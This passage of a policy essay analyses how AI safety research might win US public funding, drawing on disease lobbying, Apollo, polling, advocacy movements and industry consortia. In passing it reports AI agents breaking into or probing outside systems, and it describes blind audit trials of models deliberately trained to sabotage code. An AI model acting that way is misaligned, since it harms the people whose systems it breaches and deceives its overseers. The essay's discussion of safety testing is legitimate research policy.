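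Bommasani argues that people who disagree about risks can still agree on shared needs such as better measurement. A society could therefore rank what several camps would use, and show legislators what each budget would buy, as P5 did. For example:

| Annual budget | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Shared testing tools and computing time |
| $20 million | The same, plus competitive research grants, with a share reserved for disputed methods |
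| $40 million | All of this, plus institutes at several universities |

Researchers could probably agree on this order, but the smallest budget would attract little political support because the shared tools it pays for create few local jobs. A society might have to fund one or two institutes earlier than scientific merit alone would justify.

Choosing the people who rank the priorities would also be difficult. The 2014 fusion panel excluded scientists from the three institutions with large machines to avoid conflicts of interest, and researchers attacked its report before it was published. Only nine of the 20 members of the committee that had to approve the report could vote, and six voted yes. An AI safety panel that excluded everyone with funding from AI companies or the field's main foundations would lose much of its expertise. P5 is a better model because it included scientists from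 the big laboratories, told them to represent the whole field, and added many members from abroad.

A consensus list could also neglect the most extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC concentrates on outcomes it can quantify, and so may play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about those risks. A reserved share for disputed work would help, provided that the society kept it when the budget got tight.

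Siegrist's rule against public bickering would be more dangerous in AI safety than in physics. The country may waste money if physicists keep quiet about a badly chosen experiment, but if AI safety researchers keep quiet about a test that misses dangerous behaviour, a company may rely on it and release an unsafe model. Researchers could agree to support the same budget request while still being free to criticise each other's methods in public, and the society could publish their dissents with the list of priorities.

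## Patients' groups and the search for an equivalent in AI

Members of Congress tend to view disease advocates more favourably than other lobbyists, according to Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012), because patients who ask for research on their disease want a treatment and don't receive the grants themselves. Legislators know that physicists who ask for physics funding may receive some of it for their own laboratories. Patients can also explain what happened to them in a minute, to someone who knows no science, and few politicians want to be seen turning them away.

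Mary Lasker had to recruit doctors to testify, but in the 1980s and 1990s groups devoted to a single disease became a political force of their own. Their advantage depends on appearing independent, but some have ties to industry. The Intercept's *New report exposes patient advocacy groups as a big pharma scam* (2016) described a study that found at least 15 patient groups had representatives of drug or biotechnology companies on their boards.

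### What disease lobbying achieved

*Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, tracks research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, covering money from NIH and from the Defense Department's congressionally directed medical programmes. Best measured advocacy through disease charities' tax records and their testimony at congressional hearings, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). She then modelled the relationship between funding and advocacy, controlling for how many people each disease killed.

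On average, each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money the following year. As with university earmarks, something else, such as a scientific breakthrough, may have increased both. The journalist Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), thought it impossible to separate cause from effect in this figure.

Best also found that legislators changed their view of whom research was meant to benefit. They had once funded the scientists who made the best case, on the assumption that everyone would benefit. As disease groups multiplied, legislators came to see patients with particular diseases as the beneficiaries. After activists won more research money for AIDS than for any other disease, other groups complained that their diseases received fewer "dollars per death". Policymakers then pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to death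 rates, although NIH officials preferred scientific criteria.

Once patients were the beneficiaries, it mattered whether they seemed to deserve help. Lung and liver cancer kill many people, but their funding rose more slowly than Best's model predicted, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*. Many people blame these illnesses on the patients' own smoking and drinking. Pancreatic cancer was also at a disadvantage, because its patients often die too soon to campaign.

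### Soft earmarks for rare diseases

In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat studied how lobbying affects grants, using data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and about 50 organisations that lobbied for research on at least one of them. They compared each disease with itself in other years, so a disease that always had both a rich charity and a large budget doesn't count as evidence that lobbying works.

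When lobbying for a disease increased, Congress tended to give it more "soft earmarks", report language that urges NIH to support research on a disease without naming a recipient. Doubling the lobbying for a disease was associated with only about one extra soft earmark every six years.

NIH responded to soft earmarks through only some of its grants. Scientists propose most NIH projects on their own initiative, but for under a third of its grants the agency advertises a subject and invites proposals. More soft earmarks were associated with more of these solicited grants. The estimated effect on projects that scientists proposed themselves was less than a third as large, and too weak to distinguish from chance. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying and soft earmarks at between 3 and 15 per cent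 of new spending on rare diseases.

Hegde and Sampat's results limit the criticism that disease lobbying diverts public research towards illnesses with powerful advocates, because a scientist studying a disease with no lobbyists could still compete for most of NIH's grants. Lobbying also rose with the number of deaths from a disease, and it was more likely to be associated with a change in funding where scientists had a good opportunity to make progress. A charity that tells a senator about a newly discovered gene may be giving Congress useful information.

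Some distortion is still possible. Fifteen per cent of new spending is a lot if it goes to the wrong diseases, and the estimated difference between the two kinds of grant is imprecise enough that chance could explain part of it. NIH's budget also doubled during the first half of the period, so the agency could satisfy campaigners without cutting anyone else's grants. Early gains can also last. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* reports that the best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding 11 years earlier.

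NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme also invited proposals on a specified subject. A victims' group could ask appropriators for report language urging NSF to issue another such call. NIH's solicited grants were about twice as large as its other grants and three times as likely to pay for a research centre, so a new call might also create laboratories that would later defend the funding.

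### Families harmed by chatbots

The closest equivalent to patients' groups in AI is the families who say that chatbots drove their children to suicide or self-harm. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after using the companion chatbot Character.AI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. She and other parents were in the room the following April when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0. Senator Josh Hawley, its sponsor, told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against it at the last minute (*Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*). The families also have organised support across the country. The National Parents Union, which applauded the vote, says it has more than 1,800 affiliated parents' groups in all 50 states (*NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act*, 2026).

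The families mainly want regulation. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves. Tech Oversight's *Letter from 500 Parents* (2026) asks for a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It also asks Congress to protect stronger state laws and families' right to sue, which could bring them compensation.

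Three other bills would order or fund research on chatbots. The table draws on a summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) and the text of the *Addictive Design Act of 2026*, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in July.

| Bill | Main rules on chatbots | Research |
|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts, through which parents control children's use | Further study of harms and best practices |
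| KIDS Act | Warnings that a chatbot is not a person, and details of suicide hotlines | A four-year government study of chatbots and minors' mental health |
| Addictive Design Act | A ban on addictive features for under-18s | $3 million for university research |

Research has not gained the families' support. In April 2026 they urged senators not to replace the GUARD Act with the minimum safeguards that technology companies would accept. They did not name the CHATBOT Act, but Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that OpenAI had approved of that bill. In June the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, after removing a duty of care from its online safety rules. ParentsSOS's *Survivor Parents ‘Deeply Disappointed’ in House Version* (2025) had called that duty the most crucial part of the earlier bill. At a press event published by the Senate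 Commerce Committee (2026), a speaker complained that the House package offered "many studies" when the government needed "to do more than just study this problem".

Patients lobby for research because nobody knows how to cure their disease. But the families believe that companies could make chatbots safer now and have chosen not to, so a study can look like an excuse for delay.

Balint's bill avoids this problem by combining research with a ban. It also requires companies to give university researchers the data they request, and sets fines of up to $10 million for refusing. That access could help researchers more than the money the bill authorises, which is only $500,000 a year if the $3 million covers all six years.

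### Fraud victims, workers and people who fear catastrophe

Victims of AI-enabled fraud are harder to organise. Many are too embarrassed to tell anyone, and other people may blame them for being fooled, much as they blame smokers for lung cancer. AARP, the American association for older people, speaks for many fraud victims. It has asked Congress to restore a tax deduction for money lost to scams, which is a form of compensation. Victims of sexual deepfakes have had more success in winning regulation. Teenage victims campaigned for the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

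Victims of cyberattacks include hospitals and large companies, which already have lobbyists. In 2025 hospital and business groups asked Congress to renew a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks. AI safety research was not among their main requests.

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have unions to represent them. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on the use of AI at work, retraining, and a say for workers in AI research. The Teamsters union wants laws requiring human drivers in self-driving trucks. These are mostly requests for regulation, with retraining as partial compensation. Workers also have mixed interests in AI safety research, because a reliable AI system can replace more of them.

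Of these groups, only people who fear a catastrophe are mainly concerned with losing control of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Meeting the first condition would take a great deal of research, but the statement's immediate demand was a ban. These campaigners also lack the families' main advantage, because they cannot describe a catastrophe that has already happened to them. Those who work in AI safety also have the physicists' problem, because they may benefit from the grants they request.

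### Would these allies support research on loss of control?

Research on present harms could help with loss of control because both problems require many of the same methods. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts after weeks of conversation, although its developer had trained it not to, researchers would have to test the model over long conversations, look for warning signs inside it and work out why the training failed. They would need similar tools to study an AI agent that escaped its operators' control.

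A draft Senate bill also brings the two concerns together. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop dangerous releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Disease lobbying also offers some encouragement. Best (2019) found in *Budget Battles* that campaigns for different diseases rarely took money from each other. Best has also argued that narrow campaigns can help broader ones, as when the breast cancer movement brought attention to a group that campaigned against environmental carcinogens.

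Disease campaigns did best while NIH's budget was growing. When budgets shrink, more money for one disease means less for another, according to *The disease olympics* (Hughes, 2013). If Congress accepts the House's cut to NSF for 2027, new money for research on chatbots and teenagers could well come from other computing grants.

A measure like dollars per death would be even worse for research on loss of control. Families can point to particular children who died after using chatbots, whereas nobody has died because humans lost control of an advanced AI system. If legislators divided money according to past deaths, this research would get nothing. The existing bills also focus on mental health, so an expert on deception by AI models would have little chance of a grant under them.

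Basic biologists face a similar difficulty, because much of their work has no particular group of patients to campaign for it. *Assuring the Future of Basic Biomedical Science* suggests that they cannot organise an effective campaign alone but might succeed with patients' help. AI safety researchers could likewise ask the families to support a call for research on detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour by AI models, which would cover both chatbots that harm teenagers and agents that escape control. Without such broad wording, the families' influence would probably bring money only for research on present harms.

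The families may have more reason to support research once a duty of care becomes law. Companies would then have to show that they had taken reasonable steps, and courts would need trustworthy tests to judge whether they had. Families suing a company would not want to rely on tests it had designed. Researchers should tell the families from the start that some of the money would go to work on loss of control. Parents who found out later might feel that researchers had used their children's deaths to fund a different cause, and legislators would listen to them.

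## Public missions, public opinion and mass movements

A public mission is a goal that ordinary voters can picture, with a clear way to tell when the country has met it, such as "Land a man on the Moon by 1970." "Lead the world in space" doesn't qualify because it has no clear end point. Patients and bereaved parents campaign for help with a harm they have already suffered, but a public mission can also win support from people who haven't been harmed.

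### Apollo

President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. NASA's share of federal spending rose almost fivefold by 1966 and then fell steeply.

| Fiscal year | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.9% |
| 1962 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 3.5% |
| 1968 | 2.7% |
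| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 1.9% |
| 1972 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 1.0% |

NASA's funding began to fall three years before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, so boredom after the landing cannot explain the fall. By 1966, NASA had already paid for much of the development work, and the Vietnam War was taking more of the federal budget.

Most Americans did not want to pay for Apollo. In 1961 Gallup told people that a Moon landing would cost $40 billion, or about $225 a person, and asked whether they wanted to spend it. 33 per cent said yes and 58 per cent said no. The historian Roger Launius, who collected the polls of the period, found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the time of the landing.

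Apollo relied on support from two presidents, fear of a Soviet victory in the space race, and contractors and NASA centres in many states. The publicly declared goal of a Moon landing probably helped most by making retreat embarrassing. Congress could trim NASA's budget, but cancelling the landing would have meant publicly conceding the race.

That protection covered little beyond the landing. In 1970 NASA cancelled three later landings, and between 1966 and 1975 its budget fell by about two-thirds after inflation. The agency itself survived, with large centres in Texas, Florida and Alabama, whose legislators still defend it. NASA's 2026 budget is about a third of 1 per cent of federal spending.

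### The National Cancer Act

Mary Lasker wanted a similar effort against cancer. In December 1969 her allies told President Nixon in a full-page newspaper advertisement that he could cure the disease, and suggested doing it by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. In 1971 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers to write to their senators, and they sent hundreds of thousands of letters. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act that December. It authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, and the National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $692 million in 1975.

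The campaigners had promised a cure by 1976, but none came, and the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing its war on cancer.

But the funding continued after the excitement faded. By 1980 the institute had about $1 billion a year, roughly double its 1971 budget after inflation, although its increases had lagged inflation since 1976. The act had paid for new cancer centres, and the institute now supports more than 70. Each has staff, patients and local legislators who would notice a cut. The act also let the institute send its budget request directly to the president.

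Cancer research had other advantages over the Moon program in sustaining public funding. Cancer kept killing people every year, and charities were already campaigning against it, so the funding might have lasted without a mission. Still, AI safety researchers could do as the cancer campaign did and use a short period of attention to fund lasting institutions. They should be more careful than the campaign was about what they promise, because a young field with few laboratories might not survive a failure as public as the failure to deliver a cure.

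### What mission could AI safety research state?

Voters cannot see a disaster that research prevented, so a mission would do better to promise an ability that researchers can demonstrate. The table shows how well four candidate missions meet this standard.

| Possible mission | Can voters picture it? | Can anyone measure it? | Could researchers honestly promise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an AI catastrophe | Yes | No, because a quiet year proves little | No |
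| Keep AI under human control | Yes | Only partly, because "control" has no agreed test | Not by a fixed date |
| Test every powerful AI model independently before release | Yes, much like crash tests for cars | Yes, by counting models | Yes, if they admit that a model can pass and still be dangerous |
| By 2030, find nine in ten dangerous flaws that someone has deliberately hidden in AI models | With some explanation | Yes, in a blind trial | Perhaps |

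For the blind trial, one team would train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, such as sabotaging code for one type of customer. Other teams would then have two weeks with the model to find the flaw, and the organisers would publish the results. Anthropic ran a small version in 2025. Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, and the team that failed could only question the model from outside. The main weakness of such a trial is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

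Contests can make technical progress visible to people who don't follow the research. In 2004 no vehicle finished DARPA's desert race for driverless cars, and the best covered about seven miles. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the next year.

"Keep AI under human control" is probably the best slogan, with the blind trial as the yearly measure of progress. The organisers would need to set a harder target before researchers met the old one, or legislators could conclude that the job was finished, as they did after Apollo.

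### What the polls measure

The slogan would start with wide support. In a late September AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave priority to human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

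Two other polls help separate what people approve of from what they vote on. One is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September. The other is a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The table also includes a Gallup survey for SCSP from the year before.

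| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup for SCSP, spring 2025 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned, including 38% very concerned |
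| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

Support for AI rules was already about as high in 2025 as in September 2026, so campaigners have little left to gain by persuading people that AI needs rules.

None of these questions mentioned research or its cost. People who want companies to meet safety standards may expect the companies to pay and see no need for government grants to universities. A pollster could copy Gallup's 1961 question and name a price. The hypothetical $20 million AI safety programme would cost about six cents per American, and most people would presumably agree to that. It would be more useful to ask whether they would take the money from weather research or local police, since appropriators have to make such choices.

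Agreement is also weak evidence that voters will prioritise an issue. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while far more named the cost of living. The staff were about right. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists healthcare and the Iran war alongside the economy.

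Voters did act on AI in their own towns. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, according to Mills. A proposed data centre gives people something specific to vote against and a result they can see, but stopping one does not fund research.

Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. That leaves room for the bipartisan support that appropriations need, though it may not last. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in September, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

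### September 2026

AI safety got more attention in September 2026 than ever before. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites, and on September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

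Congress did very little. House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The House instead left early and stayed away until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated by the lack of a deal (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

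Even a more active Congress might not have funded research, since legislators were mostly debating rules. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's bill, a proposed ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Hawley's bill, written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, came closest to funding research. It would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), but appropriators would still have to fund it.

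The White House chose voluntary measures. President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", but on September 29 he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. The accord could increase what companies spend on safety, but it provides no grants to universities.

One month is a short time in which to test whether public attention leads to funding. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Pentagon took four months to create DARPA, and Congress took nearly ten months to pass the law creating NASA. The attention in September 2026 also came long after agencies had written their 2027 budget requests, and just before an election. A fairer test would be whether the final 2027 appropriations, or the 2028 requests, include more money for AI safety research.

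The comparison with Sputnik is also discouraging because President Eisenhower and the Senate's Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson, both wanted a space agency in 1958. In September 2026, by contrast, the president and the Speaker both opposed new rules, and the Senate's Republican leaders doubted that any bill would move. Rishi Sunak could turn public interest in AI into a British taskforce in 2023 because he wanted one and needed no separate vote. Public attention seems to produce money quickly when someone with power over the budget already wants to spend it.

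Researchers can at least prepare by drafting bill text in advance. Appropriators who feel pressure to act on AI could raise the minimum funding for NIST's AI work with a few lines, but someone has to give them those lines while the pressure lasts.

### Should AI safety have a mass movement?

Some campaigners think the field needs enough organised supporters to make inaction politically damaging. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued against this in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

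In Leicht's view, a movement holds together by agreeing on a demand and judging itself by whether it gets it. But useful AI safety policy changes with the technology. A movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but AI campaigners have no comparable number to guide them. Leicht therefore expected anger about jobs, inequality or technology companies to take over such a movement.

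Leicht also thought a movement could damage the support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. He believed they did so because they thought the public's opposition was genuine. If AI safety foundations had paid to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. And because the same foundations fund researchers and policy groups, opponents could blame those researchers and groups for whatever protesters did. He preferred separate organisations for particular groups and issues, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

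Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, contains the main replies. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. The AI safety movement alone could never match the industry's money, including its election spending, so the movement needs allies who care about jobs, children and surveillance. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls these concerns "side roads" to the same destination. Leicht fears that these concerns would push extinction risk off the agenda, but extinction risk already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic.

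Supporters of a movement can also point out that moderation has not always worked. Leading AI companies strongly opposed California's SB 1047, a fairly modest safety bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Events since then have given both sides some evidence. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, which suggests that fear of superintelligence alone does not draw large crowds. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted in the online forum of the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Leicht had warned of this kind of association. Transformer draws the opposite lesson, that angry people need a peaceful organisation to join, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives.

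### Which arguments apply to research budgets

Most of this dispute concerns regulation. Changing demands, for example, are a much smaller problem for research funding. Campaigners can ask for research on controlling AI every year even as scientists change their methods, just as cancer charities kept asking for cancer research while treatments changed over decades. McCoy's case for a broad coalition is also mainly about winning votes for a law. A coalition might get a law passed in a single month, but few protesters will call a subcommittee's staff every spring about a $20 million programme.

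Leicht's worry that other causes would take over applies to budgets. As with the families harmed by chatbots, the money would probably go to research on the other members' concerns unless advocates got loss-of-control research into the coalition's written requests early.

The accusation of manufactured support probably does more damage to campaigns for research funding than to campaigns for regulation. A foundation that pays for a campaign for stricter rules gains nothing obvious. If it pays for a campaign for research grants that its own grantees then receive, opponents will call the campaign self-interested, with some justification.

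Party politics is the other serious danger. A movement that Republicans associate with Sanders might help to pass regulation under a Democratic majority, but research funding would also have to survive Republican majorities. Trump has already blamed the "Radical Left" for concern about AI risk. Researchers seeking money from Republican appropriators such as Jerry Moran and Susan Collins would therefore do better to send veterans and people from local hospitals and universities than a national protest group. Leicht's narrow organisations suit that work, if they disclose their funders.

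## Industry demand for public safety research

Companies can lobby for research in years when the public has lost interest, because many of them already pay people to follow the budget. They usually do so for one or more of these reasons:

- The research lowers a cost they share, such as the cost of checking that a chatbot won't reveal customers' details.
- Grants train doctoral students, whom companies later hire.
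- The research produces a standard they can sell against. A company can tell a cautious hospital that its product passed a test designed by NIST.
- Funding research can delay harsher rules, because a company can tell legislators to wait for the results.

A company that wants a useful test will complain if the research is poor, but one that wants delay may be content with research that never reaches a conclusion.

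### Sematech

American chip makers lost much of their market to Japanese companies in the 1980s. In 1987 and 1988, 14 of the American companies formed Sematech, a consortium to improve the way they made chips. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that a military advisory board had warned that the industry's decline might threaten national security, which helped persuade the government to pay half of Sematech's $200 million annual budget.

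GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that members had to supply at least the other half. Under the original terms, each company paid 1 per cent of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $500 million in chip sales therefore paid $5 million for a share in a $200 million programme.

The original plan was to give Sematech $100 million a year in public money for five years, through fiscal 1992, according to GAO's *Federal Research*. The companies would then take over the whole cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988). As the date approached, Sematech asked for an extension. The libertarian magazine Reason (1992) treated the request as typical of industrial policy. Even DARPA, which supervised the grant and had strongly supported Sematech, thought the industry should start paying. Three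 members left in 1992, and Tech Monitor reported that only half the members said they were breaking even or seeing a return.

The government nevertheless kept funding Sematech until fiscal 1996, when the two agreed to end the funding. The remaining members then contributed more than they had before, which is the best evidence that they valued the research.

What taxpayers gained is less clear. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that Sematech members spent slightly less on research, relative to sales, than they would have otherwise. They concluded that Sematech mainly kept companies from duplicating each other's work, a benefit the companies could have paid for themselves. Flamm and Wang reply that members might spend less even if the research also helped outsiders. They cite a study that found some signs that Sematech's technical announcements raised nonmembers' share prices.

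Sematech shows that industry can win public money and keep it for several years past the planned end. When that money stopped, members took over the programme, which helped them make better chips. They would have had little reason to take over research that only protected other people, so an AI consortium on the same terms might lose its least commercial safety work when its public money stopped.

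The consortium would also need a broad membership. If its budget were $100 million a year, with companies supplying half and none paying more than 15 per cent of that half, each company could pay at most $7.5 million. The consortium would then need at least seven companies. Only six signed the White House accord in September 2026.

The chip industry remained interested in public research after Sematech's subsidy ended. According to SSTI's *Microelectronics Research Centers Selected*, the industry's trade association later agreed to pay half the cost of new university research centres, with DARPA and Sematech each paying a quarter. Decades later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) was still arguing for federal research, citing government work in the 1990s on the lithography now used to make advanced chips.

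### What each kind of company has requested

The leading AI developers have asked for government testing more often than for research grants. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute and improve federal testing for national security risks. OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. Both companies contribute to Britain's Alignment Project, but in the United States they have increasingly turned to private evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

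Companies that deploy AI have a better reason to want public standards, since they have to choose between products they cannot easily test. Their requests have been irregular. In 2021 a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) asked for $70.4 million for NIST's AI work, more than the $55 million minimum Congress set for 2026. Trade groups including the i2Coalition, which represents web hosts and data centres, have also signed a separate letter supporting NIST's research on AI standards.

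Insurers need to know how often AI systems fail before they can price a policy. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that insurers in other industries have funded safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk. In late 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to approve policies that exclude losses linked to AI. An insurer that excludes those losses has much less reason to pay for research into preventing them.

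Testing firms and other specialists in AI oversight would gain the most relative to their size, because a respected public standard would give them something to test against. Three such organizations have been small but reliable allies, signing three successive letters in support of NIST's AI budget: FAR.AI, which researches AI safety; Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks; and ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules.

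Defence contractors have shown little interest in NIST's budget since 2024, when Palantir and Scale AI signed a letter about it. They can seek military contracts instead, and if AI Forge produces useful tools, they may prefer to defend DARPA's budget.

### The letters for NIST's AI budget

The letters are the best public record of which companies will ask Congress for this money. The table compares the lists published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) with the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, which outside organisations sent to House appropriators in April 2026.

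| | April 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Signatories | 88 | 24 | 26 |
| Companies | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Large AI developers | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Anthropic | None |
| Request | $47.7 million extra for NIST's AI work | $47.7 million extra for NIST's AI work | More than the $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026 |

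Companies were more likely to leave than any other group. Of the 39 companies and trade associations on the 2024 list, 36 did not sign in 2025, including IBM, Mastercard, Salesforce and the National Retail Federation. About two-thirds of the universities and non-profits also left. Google and Meta signed none of the three letters.

The 2024 and 2025 letters are similar enough to compare, since they ask for the same sum in nearly the same words. But the fall in company support was probably smaller than it looks. BSA, a trade association for software companies, helped lead the 2024 effort, and several of the companies that signed, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, were its members. BSA did not sign in 2025, so many companies may have dropped out because nobody they knew asked them to sign.

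The politics had also changed. In 2024 the signatories supported a request NIST had already made. By May 2025 NIST had not yet submitted its 2026 budget, so the organisers reused the figure from the Biden administration's last request. A company that signed would have been asking the Trump administration's NIST to spend more on the AI Safety Institute, weeks before the administration dropped that name.

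That explanation works less well for 2026. The organisers presented the money as support for President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the administration itself wanted to raise NIST's AI spending for 2027. The HR software company Workday and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, signed again after missing a year, but no leading AI developer signed, not even Anthropic.

More signatures did not bring more money. After 88 organisations signed a letter in 2024, Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution, and NIST did not get the requested increase. After only 24 signed in 2025, Congress set a $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentioned its letter when it welcomed the 2026 bill (MacKenzie, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*), but there is no good way to tell whether the letter helped.

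Signing a letter costs almost nothing, especially for an industry that spends heavily on elections. A company would show more commitment by sending its own lobbyists to ask the appropriations subcommittees for a particular sum. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for CAISI. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment to raise that to $100 million because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The companies whose models CAISI tests could help to estimate that amount.

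### If AI companies do the best safety research

Legislators may ask why taxpayers should fund safety research when AI companies can do it better. The companies have the most capable models, including unreleased ones, and know how they trained them. A university team often gets no more access than a paying customer. On this view, a $20 million programme would fund worse research on older models.

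The objection is persuasive for research into new training methods, which companies can test on their best models. It is weaker for research that anyone can do on downloadable models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which CAISI has evaluated. It does not apply to independent measurement, because a company cannot independently evaluate its own product.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can add. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report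 alone.

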